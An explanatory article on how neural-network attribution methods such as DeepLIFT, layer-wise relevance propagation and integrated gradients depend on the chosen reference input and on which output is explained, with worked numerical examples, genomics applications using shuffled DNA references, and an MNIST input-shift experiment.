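# How neural network attributions by DeepLIFT and relevance propagation depend on the reference and the output explained

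## How attribution methods use a reference

A feature attribution explains a single output of a neural network by giving each input feature (such as a pixel, a word or a person's income) a number for how much it contributed to that output. Additive methods divide one quantity, such as the network's score for the class "cat", among the input features, with positive shares for features that raised the score and negative shares for features that lowered it. Researchers use attributions to check whether a classifier relies on sensible evidence, to find faults in a network, or to pick out patterns in data, such as the short stretches of DNA to which a protein binds.

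*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures). *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Both methods work backward through the network from the output to the inputs, and both depend on two choices that the network does not determine. One is the explained output, which is the quantity to divide among the inputs. The other is the reference, which many papers call the baseline, and which is the input that the explanation compares with the actual input.

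*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) traces the need for a reference to how people assign blame, which is by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. A neural network offers no direct way to leave a feature out because it needs a value for every input, so some value has to stand for "missing". *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) points out that a real input can also take any such value. For example, a black pixel may mean either that nothing is there or that something black is there.

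### Layers, gradients and saturation

A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer consists of simple units, or neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. For neuron j this gives

zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ

where xᵢ is the i-th incoming number, wᵢⱼ the weight on that connection and bⱼ the bias. The neuron then applies a fixed nonlinear function f and passes f(zⱼ) to the next layer. A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Training sets the weights and biases. Attribution methods leave them as they are.

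A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1 by computing e^zᵢ / Σₖ e^zₖ for each class i, where zᵢ is the logit of class i. For instance, logits of 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12.

The gradient measures how fast the output changes as a feature changes slightly, and it can badly misstate the feature's importance. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input, 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient-based explanation gives x no importance, although x, the only input, is responsible for the entire output. This happens because of saturation, where a feature has already had its full effect and changing it slightly no longer changes the output.

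Deleting features one at a time does not avoid the problem. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs and levels off once the sum reaches 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so each input looks unimportant even though the output would fall if both were set to 0.

An inactive ReLU, one that returns 0, can hide a feature in the same way. In *Not Just A Black Box* (2016), the first DeepLIFT preprint, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues consider a small network whose hidden ReLU has the value 2 when both inputs are 0. Setting both inputs to −1 switches the ReLU off and lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.1. The gradients at that point are zero, so they don't account for the drop. Comparing the ReLU's new value with its earlier value of 2 attributes a third of the drop to one input and two thirds to the other.

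The remedy in all three cases is to measure a finite change from another point, called the reference, instead of an infinitesimal change at the input.

### Four formulas

Write S for the explained output, x for the input and x′ for the reference.

**Gradient×input** multiplies each feature's value by its gradient:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Ancona and colleagues explain the multiplication in gradient×input with a model of two investments, in which the final capital is 1.05 times the money in the first plus 10 times the money in the second. The gradient measures sensitivity and is larger for the second investment, which is useful for deciding where to put the next dollar. Gradient×input measures contribution. If the investor has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second, it attributes $105,000 of the final capital to the first and $10,000 to the second.

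**Integrated gradients**, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has moved:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the saturated example above, with a reference of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives x an attribution of 1, which is the full change in the output. The attributions always sum to the output minus the reference output, S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line, and the user can check completeness to see whether there were enough points.

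**LRP** begins by setting the relevance of the output neuron equal to its own value, S(x). Each neuron j then passes its relevance Rⱼ down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. Under the epsilon rule, the amount that goes from neuron j to neuron i is

Rᵢ←ⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

and the relevance of neuron i is the sum of everything that arrives there. The small number ε prevents the fraction from growing without limit when zⱼ is close to zero. Because zⱼ includes the bias, the shares do not add up exactly. Bach and colleagues work out the remainder: with ε near zero, the inputs together receive Rⱼ(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ), and the bias absorbs the rest, or adds to the total if its sign is opposite to that of zⱼ. A larger ε absorbs relevance too, and a very large one absorbs nearly all of it.

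**DeepLIFT** runs the network twice, on the input and on the reference, and records the activation of every neuron both times. It then explains differences by differences. Let Δ stand for "value on the input minus value on the reference". The multiplier from a neuron x to a later neuron t is the contribution of x to the change in t, per unit of change in x:

m(x→t) = C(Δx, Δt) / Δx

Two rules supply the multipliers for single steps. The Linear rule covers weighted sums, where the multiplier is simply the weight: m(xᵢ→zⱼ) = wᵢⱼ. The bias drops out because it is the same in both runs. For a nonlinear function of one number, such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule takes the ratio of the change in output to the change in input:

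m(z→f(z)) = (f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′)

When z is very close to z′, the derivative takes the place of the ratio. A chain rule then joins the steps:

m(xᵢ→t) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ→yⱼ) · m(yⱼ→t)

where the yⱼ are the neurons between xᵢ and t. This has the same form as the chain rule for derivatives, so a single backward pass yields the multiplier from every input to the explained output. The attribution is Rᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · m(xᵢ→S). Shrikumar and colleagues also offer an alternative to Rescale, the RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative changes separately. Multipliers are still in use: *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), a method for explaining vision models through concepts, builds one of its variants on them.

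DeepLIFT's attributions satisfy completeness, also called "summation-to-delta", as long as the network only adds numbers and applies functions of one variable. Completeness can fail when a network multiplies activations together. Ancona and colleagues mention the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂), which rises from 0 at the reference (0, 0) to 4 at the input (3, 2). Rescale combined with the ordinary gradient of the product gives 4 to each input, for a total of 8 instead of 4. The 2016 preprint had a separate rule for products that divides the credit evenly, giving 2 to each input.

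### One neuron and three references

The smallest useful example is a single neuron with two inputs:

y = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1)

At the input (2, 1) the weighted sum is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, so y = 3.

The gradient there is (1, 2), and gradient×input gives (2, 2). These sum to 4 although the output is 3. The missing −1 is the bias, to which gradient×input gives no share. LRP's epsilon rule does the same thing by another route. The neuron has relevance 3, each input contributed 2 to a sum of 3, and so each receives 2/3 of 3, which is 2. (With ε at 0.01 the figure is 1.993.)

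DeepLIFT needs a reference, here (0, 0), where the weighted sum is −1 and the ReLU returns 0. Between the reference and the input, the weighted sum rises by 4 and the output by 3, so the Rescale multiplier is 3/4. x₁ therefore receives 2 × 1 × 3/4 = 1.5 and x₂ receives 1 × 2 × 3/4 = 1.5. The total is 3, exactly the output minus the reference output. Because of the bias, the first unit of the rise in the weighted sum only brings the neuron to its threshold and adds nothing to the output. The Rescale rule spreads that loss over both inputs in proportion to their contributions to the rise.

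Two other references give quite different results.

| Reference | Reference output | Output minus reference output | DeepLIFT attribution (x₁, x₂) | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | (1.5, 1.5) | What did both inputs do, starting from zero? |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 2 | (0, 2) | With x₁ already at 2, what did raising x₂ from 0 to 1 do? |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | (1, 0) | With x₂ already at 1, what did raising x₁ from 1 to 2 do? |

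Only the reference differs between the rows of the table. Depending on the reference, the inputs receive equal attributions, or only x₂ receives any, or only x₁ does. All three attributions are complete and none contains an error. Completeness only requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the reference. This holds for any reference, so completeness can't be used to choose between references. The table also illustrates a general rule for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, which is that a feature whose value equals its reference value receives zero attribution, however much the network depends on it.

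Integrated gradients agree with DeepLIFT in all three rows. For a single neuron they have to, because the average slope of a function between two points is the same number as the ratio in the Rescale rule. Across several layers the two can part, since the chain rule is exact for derivatives but not, in general, for ratios of finite differences. Sundararajan and colleagues base an objection on this: DeepLIFT and LRP can give different attributions to two networks that return the same output for every possible input. Here is such a pair:

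A = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Networks A and B both return 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the reference (0, 0). DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for A and (2, −1) for B, while integrated gradients give (1.5, −0.5) for both. LRP gives the same attributions as DeepLIFT if its denominators leave out the bias, and (3, −1) for both networks if they include it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), lists DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule among the methods that give equivalent networks the same attributions, but A and B are a counterexample.

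A DeepLIFT score can depend on the network's wiring as well as on the reference, though it is less clear how often the wiring matters in practice. Ancona and colleagues compared attribution methods on image and text classifiers and found that DeepLIFT and integrated gradients usually agreed closely, except in a recurrent text model, whose gates multiply activations together.

### References that nobody states

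The formulas for gradient×input and the epsilon rule do not include a reference. Bach and colleagues present this as a feature of LRP, which needs no point other than the input image. The equivalence results of Ancona and colleagues suggest that these methods implicitly use a fixed reference.

They begin by rewriting the methods in a common form. Ordinary backpropagation computes a gradient by multiplying weights and derivatives f′(z) along every path from an input to the output and adding up the paths. Ancona and colleagues keep this procedure and replace f′(z) at each nonlinearity by another quantity g:

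- for gradient×input, g = f′(z), and the final step multiplies by xᵢ;
- for LRP with the epsilon rule, g = f(z)/z, and the final step multiplies by xᵢ;
- for DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, g = (f(z) − f(z′))/(z − z′), and the final step multiplies by xᵢ − xᵢ′.

The LRP line assumes that the denominators include the bias and that ε is small enough to neglect. Two results follow almost at once.

LRP with the epsilon rule is the same as gradient×input in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, because for a ReLU both f(z)/z and the derivative are 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. Shrikumar and colleagues had already proved this in 2016 by following the relevance through two successive layers. The activation in the denominator of one step cancels the same activation in the numerator of the next, leaving only the weights and the input value. This equivalence also explains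 why LRP gave the same answer for networks A and B once the bias was in the denominator, since gradients do not depend on how a function is written.

Second, LRP with the epsilon rule is the same as DeepLIFT with an all-zero reference if the network has no biases and every nonlinearity satisfies f(0) = 0, as ReLU and tanh do. In such a network a zero input produces zero at every neuron, so z′ and f(z′) are zero and the DeepLIFT ratio becomes f(z)/z. For instance, without its bias, the neuron in the example becomes ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂), which returns 4 at (2, 1). Gradient×input, LRP and DeepLIFT with a zero reference then all give (2, 2).

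Both conditions matter. With the bias of −1 restored, LRP gives (2, 2), while DeepLIFT from zero gives (1.5, 1.5). *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) restates the equivalence without the condition on biases, which makes it false for this neuron. The sigmoid function fails the condition f(0) = 0 because it equals 0.5 at zero. At z = 0.01, the ratio f(z)/z is about 50, while the slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP's attributions in sigmoid networks were concentrated on a few features and of little use.

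Gradient×input has a reference of zero in the sense that it is a straight-line estimate of how far the output would fall if every input went to zero. Biases can make it disagree with DeepLIFT from zero, because gradient×input extends the local slope all the way to zero, while DeepLIFT uses the network's actual output there. For the example neuron, gradient×input estimates a fall of 4, from 3 to −1, but the actual fall is 3 because the ReLU stops at 0.

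Because gradient×input has a hidden reference of zero, it gives any feature whose value is zero a score of 0, whatever its weight. If the input of the example neuron is changed to (2, 0), then y = 1 and gradient×input gives (2, 0). With (2, 1) as the reference, DeepLIFT instead gives x₂ a score of −2, because having x₂ at 0 rather than 1 lowers the output by two. The change in x₂ fully explains why the output is lower than at (2, 1), and a zero reference cannot show this.

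According to Sarpong and Commey, every additive attribution method requires a reference, whether or not it is stated. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a study of weather-style forecasting networks, classifies gradient×input and LRP as "implicit-baseline" methods and integrated gradients as an "explicit-baseline" method. LRP's implicit reference is zero under the epsilon rule, but other LRP rules can have different references, called root points, built into them.

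Zero can be an acceptable reference. Ancona and colleagues observe that the output for an all-zero input is often close to zero, and they consider the choice "reasonable, although arbitrary". Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when the reference output is near zero, the attributions sum to roughly the output itself, so a reader can interpret them without thinking about the reference. They also want the reference to be empty of signal, because a low score doesn't guarantee this. A tiny, carefully designed alteration can push a picture's score for some class to zero while the picture still shows an object, and using that picture as the reference would bring its own features into the explanation. Shrikumar and colleagues give looser advice. They suggest asking what one wants to measure differences against and using knowledge of the subject. This suits the example neuron better, because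 the right row of the table depends on the question being asked.

### The output to explain

The output to explain is chosen separately from the reference. Higgs and colleagues note that most attribution methods divide a single number among the inputs, while most networks produce several numbers. Their own network forecasts the three variables of the Lorenz-63 system, a standard model of chaos, from their current values. Applying one method to one forecast therefore gives nine scores, one for each pair of input and output. To display the scores, they sum the absolute values over the outputs. This discards the signs, although they report that the signs most sharply separate one family of methods from another.

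In a classifier, the output explained can be, for example, the logit of one class, its probability, or the difference between two logits. This choice can change the sign of an input's attribution, as the example neuron shows. Let y be the logit for class A and x₁ the logit for a second class, B. At the input (2, 1) the logits are 3 and 2, and at the reference (0, 0) both are 0. DeepLIFT's attribution is (1.5, 1.5) for A's logit, as before, and (2, 0) for B's. For A's lead over B, which is the difference between the logits, the attribution is (−0.5, 1.5), which sums to the lead of 1. So, with the same reference, x₁ raised A's logit but reduced A's lead over B. Someone who asks why the network favours A will draw opposite conclusions about x₁ from these two explanations unless they know which output each one explains.

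Changing the reference alters the distances xᵢ − xᵢ′, the reference output and, in DeepLIFT, the multipliers at the nonlinearities. Changing the explained output alters S but not the reference. Completeness holds after either change, so checking it does not reveal that the reference or the explained output has changed.

Software often chooses both the reference and the output to explain by default. In innsight, the R package that Koenen and Wright describe, DeepLIFT uses a reference of all zeros unless the user supplies another. The package also ignores the network's last activation function by default, so for a softmax classifier it explains a logit rather than a probability.

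## DNA sequences: which sequence to compare with

Researchers who study DNA can use knowledge of the subject to choose a reference. DNA is a string of four letters, A, C, G and T. Proteins called transcription factors help switch genes on and off by binding to short patterns in the string, known as motifs. GATA1, for example, binds to sequences such as GATAA and GATTA. Researchers train networks to predict from a sequence whether a protein binds there, or how open the DNA is to proteins in general. They use attributions to find which letters contributed to a prediction, and treat high-scoring stretches as candidate motifs.

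### Why an all-zero input is not a sequence

A neural network takes numbers as input, so each position in a DNA sequence is usually turned into four numbers, one per letter. This is called one-hot encoding. *ChromBPNet* (Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues, 2025) encodes A as (1, 0, 0, 0), C as (0, 1, 0, 0), G as (0, 0, 1, 0) and T as (0, 0, 0, 1). A sequence of 200 letters becomes a 4 by 200 table with exactly one 1 at each position.

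An input of all zeros has no letter at any position, so it doesn't encode any DNA sequence, whereas an all-black image is still an image. The training data contain no such input, so they don't determine the network's output for it.

With an all-zero reference, DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that return the same output for every DNA sequence. For example, a neuron that takes a single position as input, with a weight of 5 for A, a weight of 1 for each other letter, and no bias, returns 5 for an A and 1 for any other letter. Subtracting 2 from every weight and adding a bias of 2 leaves these outputs unchanged. However, DeepLIFT's score for an A falls from 5 to 3, and its score for a C falls from 1 to −1. Integrated gradients change in the same way, because the two versions give different outputs for the all-zero input.

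In their 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting the mean weight at each position in the first layer and adding it to the bias. This gives the second version above, since the mean of 5, 1, 1 and 1 is 2. An all-zero input then produces the neuron's average response to the four letters, and a score of 3 for A means that A raises the response by 3 above that average. They tested the method on a network that had to detect GATA and CAGATG occurring together. DeepLIFT gave both patterns large scores, while gradient×input missed GATA.

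### Letter frequencies and shuffled copies

For the 2017 version of DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues used two other references. One fills every position with the letter frequencies expected in background DNA, such as (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3) for A, C, G and T. If all four frequencies are 0.25, each position's total score is the same as with the zero reference after the 2016 correction. The frequency reference needs no change to the weights, and it can reflect that some letters are more common than others. But no real DNA sequence has a position that is 30% A, and a nonlinear network's output on an average sequence generally differs from its average output on real sequences.

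The other reference is a shuffled copy of the sequence, which still has one letter per position. A plain shuffle keeps the count of each letter. A dinucleotide shuffle also keeps the count of each pair of neighbouring letters, so a sequence with 12 CG pairs still has 12 after shuffling. *Tutorial A3* in the documentation for tangermeme, a Python library for genomic models, recommends dinucleotide shuffles partly because cells can chemically mark CG pairs by methylation.

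| Reference | Keeps | Removes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Length only | Every letter | Not a sequence; scores depend on how the first layer's weights are written |
| Letter frequencies | Average composition of background DNA | Letter order, motifs and the sequence's own composition | Not a sequence, because positions hold fractions |
| Plain shuffle | The sequence's own letter counts | Letter order, motifs and pair counts | Scores mix the effect of motifs with that of letter pairs |
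| Dinucleotide shuffle | Letter counts and pair counts | Most longer patterns, including motifs | Scores leave out what the network draws from composition |

The choice among the last three rows depends on whether composition should count as part of the explanation. Suppose a network predicts open DNA partly because a region is rich in G and C. The many Gs and Cs can receive credit for that if the reference is background frequencies, but not if it is a shuffled copy, which has just as many.

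Another problem with shuffling is that a shuffled copy matches the original at some positions by chance, or about a quarter of all positions if all letters are equally common. Those positions score exactly zero, even in the middle of a motif, so users average the scores over several shuffles. The tangermeme tutorial inserts two copies of one motif into a random sequence and scores it with 1, 2, 5, 20 and 50 shuffles. With a single shuffle, several motif letters score zero. As the number of shuffles grows, the scores of the two copies become similar.

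The zeros can be useful when the user wants to study only part of a sequence. The same tutorial shuffles 25 letters around one of the motifs and leaves the rest of the sequence unchanged, so the attributions show only what those 25 letters add.

### The 2017 simulation and RevealCancel

In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues compared attribution methods on artificial DNA, where they knew which letters mattered. They drew sequences of 200 letters with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for A, C, G and T. They then inserted up to three copies each of motifs for GATA1 and TAL1, another transcription factor. A quarter of the sequences had both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. They trained a small network on three yes-or-no tasks: detecting whether a sequence had both motifs, the GATA1 motif, or the TAL1 motif.

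All the methods used the frequency reference, including gradient×input, which used the difference from the reference in place of the raw input. The differences between the methods therefore came from their rules, not from the reference. For each test sequence, the researchers took the five stretches that best matched each motif and compared each stretch's match strength with its total attribution.

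The methods failed in different ways:

- Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU, gave TAL1 motifs positive scores on the GATA1 task, where they are irrelevant. On the joint task it scored them no higher when GATA1 was also present.
- Guided backpropagation and gradient×input both showed a sudden jump in score at a certain match strength and little difference beyond it, so weak matches could receive far too much credit.
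- Gradient×input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule sometimes gave a strong TAL1 motif a score of zero or less on the joint task, although the sequence contained both motifs.

The misses on the joint task have a simple analogue. A "both present" signal behaves roughly like the minimum of two signals, because it is only as strong as the weaker one. A network can compute the minimum with one ReLU:

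min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂)

If i₁ = 5 and i₂ = 3, and both have a reference of 0, the ReLU receives 5 − 3 = 2 and returns 2, so the output is 5 − 2 = 3. The Rescale multiplier is 2/2 = 1, so the inputs contribute 5 and −3 to the ReLU's output. The formula subtracts that output, so i₁ gets a total contribution of 5 − 5 = 0 and i₂ gets 3. The smaller input receives all the credit, although the output would have been 0 if either input had stayed at 0. Gradient×input and integrated gradients give the same answer, because the gradient for i₁ is zero along the whole path from (0, 0) to (5, 3).

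The RevealCancel rule keeps the reference and changes how the ReLU shares out its output. It splits the change in the ReLU's input into a positive part P and a negative part N, here 5 and −3. It then measures the effect of each part twice, once on its own and once after the other part has arrived, and takes the average. With z′ for the ReLU's input on the reference:

Δf⁺ = ½[f(z′ + P) − f(z′)] + ½[f(z′ + P + N) − f(z′ + N)]

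Δf⁻ = ½[f(z′ + N) − f(z′)] + ½[f(z′ + P + N) − f(z′ + P)]

In the example, the positive part receives ½(5 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 3.5 and the negative part ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 5) = −1.5, which sum to 2, as they should. After the subtraction, i₁ is left with 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 and i₂ with 1.5, so each input gets half the minimum.

RevealCancel can also amplify noise. Suppose a ReLU receives 0 on the reference, and on the actual input it receives +2 and −3, a total of −1. It outputs 0 both times, so Rescale passes nothing back. RevealCancel passes back +1 and −1, because the positive input alone would have changed the output. In a layer that detects motifs, these inputs may come from nothing but random letters. Shrikumar and colleagues got the cleanest results on DNA by using Rescale in the two convolutional layers, which slide pattern detectors along the sequence, and RevealCancel in the last, fully connected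 layer. This combination corrected the misses on the joint task.

A later test on the same kind of data supports the mixture. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) compares several methods' attributions with Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order of switching features from their reference values to their actual ones. Estimating the Shapley values took about 800,000 sampling steps for each of 50 sequences. Among methods that work backward through the network, the mixture came closest to these values.

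### How much the reference matters

The 2017 simulation was easier than real DNA, where motifs cluster together and favour certain positions. Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022), two of whom had created DeepLIFT, built a harder test in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, and this time they varied the reference.

The researchers took 400-letter regions of open DNA from five human cell lines and found the motifs in them with standard software. They then shuffled each region, preserving how often each pair of adjacent letters occurred, and put the motifs back in their original positions. This scrambled any motifs the software had overlooked, so the researchers knew fairly well which positions should score highly. They fine-tuned two existing networks on the data for each cell line, ranked the positions in each sequence by the size of their attributions,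 and measured how consistently motif positions came above the others.

DeepLIFT recovered the motifs better with several dinucleotide-shuffled references than with zeros or letter frequencies. More shuffles helped, though the gains tapered off after 20. The choice between using Rescale everywhere and mixing it with RevealCancel made little difference by comparison. RevealCancel had stood out in 2017, but the main comparison that year did not vary the reference. Prakash and colleagues also note that the newer implementations of DeepLIFT did not include RevealCancel.

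However, the test may overstate the advantage of shuffled references. The background of every sequence was itself a dinucleotide shuffle, so a shuffled copy was nearly the same sequence with its motifs scrambled. Real DNA has other structure that shuffling destroys, so the advantage could be smaller there.

Integrated gradients had a further problem, and sometimes did worse than gradient×input. Even when the reference is a real sequence, the points on the straight line between it and the input are mixtures of letters. Prakash and colleagues found that the logits did not change smoothly along this line and sometimes moved away from their final value first. DeepLIFT avoids these intermediate inputs because it runs the network only on the reference and the input.

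### Current practice

Dinucleotide shuffling has since become common. BPNet is a network that predicts, letter by letter, where a given transcription factor binds. ChromBPNet adapts it to predict how open the DNA is from 2,114 letters at a time. For each input, Pampari and colleagues make 20 dinucleotide-shuffled copies, compute DeepLIFT scores against each copy and average the scores. The program TF-MoDISco then gathers high-scoring stretches from thousands of sequences and groups them into motifs.

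The motifs found with ChromBPNet depend on which of its two outputs researchers explain. One output is the total number of cuts an enzyme makes in a region, which measures how open the region is. The other is the distribution of those cuts along the region. In an early version of the model, trained on a leukaemia cell line, scores for the total yielded the motifs of well-known transcription factors. Scores for the distribution yielded several patterns that matched no known factor and strongly resembled the enzyme's cutting preferences. Pampari and colleagues then trained a separate, small network to account for these preferences. They used DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco to check that this network had not learned any transcription factor motifs, and filtered its training data more strictly until none appeared.

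Most work from 2025 and 2026 follows the same pattern. *ETNet* (2025) and *UniChrom* (2026), two models of contacts between distant stretches of DNA, both use DeepLIFT with dinucleotide-shuffled references. tangermeme's *deep lift shap* function makes 20 such shuffles by default. *PISA*, part of the BPReveal toolkit for BPNet-style models, uses code derived from DeepSHAP, the version of DeepLIFT that averages over many references. PISA's scores sum to the prediction minus the average prediction over a set of reference sequences.

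Researchers now use such attributions in further experiments. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* (2026) used ChromBPNet models for 189 cell types and disabled motifs computationally by replacing each letter with the one whose DeepLIFT score was closest to zero. *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility* (2026) used DeepSHAP scores and TF-MoDISco to find the motifs it studied. A poor reference could therefore affect which motifs researchers find and how they test them.

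Other references are still used. *Cross‐Species Prediction of Transcription Factor Binding by Adversarial Training* (2024) uses all zeros. *Cell-type-directed design of synthetic enhancers* (2023) uses 250 random regions of the genome. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) uses ten dinucleotide shuffles for DeepLIFT but zeros for integrated gradients, so any difference between the two sets of scores could come from the method or the reference.

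*DARDN* (2024) uses a network to distinguish sites where the protein CTCF binds in all cell types from sites where it binds only in a particular cancer. The reference consists of the average letter frequencies at each position in a sample of the first group, and the explained output is the logit for the second. The scores therefore describe how a cancer-specific site differs from an ordinary CTCF site rather than from random DNA.

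*Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025), a review of methods in genetics, reports that there is no consensus or guideline on selecting a reference. The tangermeme tutorial, whose author made dinucleotide shuffling the default, expresses doubt that anyone knows the best reference, in part because "there is not really a clear way to evaluate references".

### When a shuffled sequence still scores highly

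According to the tangermeme tutorial, an ideal reference is a biologically plausible sequence for which the network does not predict the activity in question. Shuffled sequences sometimes fail the second condition, even though shuffling is meant to break up the motifs. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, fine-tuned DNA language models to recognize the binding sites of individual transcription factors. For TBP, real binding sites scored 0.745 on average, and entirely random sequences scored 0.983. Dinucleotide-shuffled copies of the binding sites scored 0.724 higher than the negative examples, so shuffling had removed little of what the network responded to.

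If the reference scored about as high as the sequence being explained, or higher, the difference in output that DeepLIFT divides among the letters would be close to zero or negative. The scores would still add up to that difference, but they would leave out most of the reason for the prediction. Blank inputs are no safer as references, since for CTCF a sequence with every letter masked scored 0.596, above the threshold for predicting a binding site.

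Han and Kim also show that scores for motif recovery depend partly on chance. They look for the stretch with the highest attributions and record how much of it overlaps the known motif. For a motif of L letters in a sequence of N, a randomly placed stretch overlaps by L/(N − L + 1) on average. In sequences of 512 letters, this is 0.0385 for CTCF's 19-letter motif and 0.0199 for the 10-letter motif of another factor, MAX, so equal raw scores would not mean equal success. After a correction for chance that also allows for motifs lying near the middle of a sequence, integrated gradients recovered the motifs of CTCF, GATA1 and MAX well above chance, but not those of TBP and SP1. For those two, simple classifiers based on counts of short words were nearly as accurate as the full network, which suggests that the network could classify the sequences largely without the motif. This problem does not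 affect Prakash and colleagues' ranking of references, because they compared the references on the same sequences, so the chance level was the same for all.

Before computing attributions, a user can run the network on the shuffled copies to check whether they score about as high as the original sequence. If they do, the prediction depends largely on composition, and the attributions can show this only if the reference has a different composition.

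## Handwritten digits: shifting the input encoding changes the explanation

The DNA example with the rewritten first-layer weights showed that an all-zero reference can give different scores for networks that make the same predictions. With images, the choice of pixel encoding can have a similar effect. A program can store the same greyscale image with black as 0 and white as 1, or with black as −1 and white as 0, and a network can work equally well with either encoding.

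Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested whether explanations also stay the same when the encoding changes, and found that many do not. They propose a requirement called input invariance, under which an explanation should be no more sensitive to a change in the inputs than the network is.

### A shift that the network cancels

The experiment uses two networks that differ only in their first-layer biases. Let m be a constant vector with one number per pixel, which is the same for every image. The first network receives the image x, and the second receives x + m. For each first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b, the second network has the bias b − w·m. Its weighted sum is then

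w·(x + m) + (b − w·m)

= w·x + w·m + b − w·m

= w·x + b

which is the weighted sum in the first network. Every first-layer neuron therefore has the same activation in both networks. The later layers have identical weights and biases and receive identical numbers, so the logits and predictions agree for every image.

The gradients are also the same. The derivative of a first-layer sum with respect to a pixel is that pixel's weight, which has not changed, and the later derivatives depend only on activations that have not changed either.

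The same effect occurs in the neuron from the first section, ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1). Subtracting 1 from both inputs turns (2, 1) into (1, 0), and the bias becomes −1 + 3 = 2 to compensate. The new neuron, ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 2), still returns 3 and has the same gradient, (1, 2), but gradient×input changes from (2, 2) to (1, 0).

### Which explanations changed

Kindermans and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, white on black. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons each for ten passes through the data, with pixels between 0 and 1. They then set m to −1 at every pixel and adjusted the biases, which gave a second network for pixels between −1 and 0. Both networks classified 98.3% of the digits correctly.

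Plain gradients gave identical heatmaps for the two networks, as did guided backpropagation and PatternNet, a method for finding the input patterns that drive each neuron. None of these methods multiplies by the pixel values, so the shift does not affect their heatmaps.

Passing this test alone is only weak evidence in favor of a method. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which guided backpropagation produced similar pictures even after random numbers had replaced the network's weights. If a method's output depends little on the network, it will also change little when the input is shifted and the network cancels the shift.

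The methods that divide up an output gave mixed results. The table includes two more shifts, a checkered box and a drawing of a cat, which the next subsection explains.

| Method | Reference | Every pixel lowered by 1 | Checkered box added | Cat added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | Zero, unstated | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| LRP | Zero | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Changed | Changed | Changed |
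| Integrated gradients | Black image | Same | Changed | Changed |
| PatternAttribution | Computed from the data | Same | Same | Same |

Gradient×input changes because it multiplies the unchanged gradient by x + m instead of x, which adds mᵢ times the gradient at pixel i to that pixel's score. The result of LRP, which Kindermans and colleagues treat as having a zero root point, also depends on the shifted pixel values.

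In the first encoding, zero means black, so gradient×input gives the black background a score of zero. In the second, zero means white, so the fully white parts of the digit score zero and the background can receive a nonzero score. Likewise, integrated gradients with a zero reference compares the digit with a black image in the first network and a white image in the second.

Kindermans and colleagues define the black-image reference as an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the dataset. They compute that value after the shift, so it is 0 in the first encoding and −1 in the second. Each pixel's distance from the reference is the same in both encodings, and so is the attribution.

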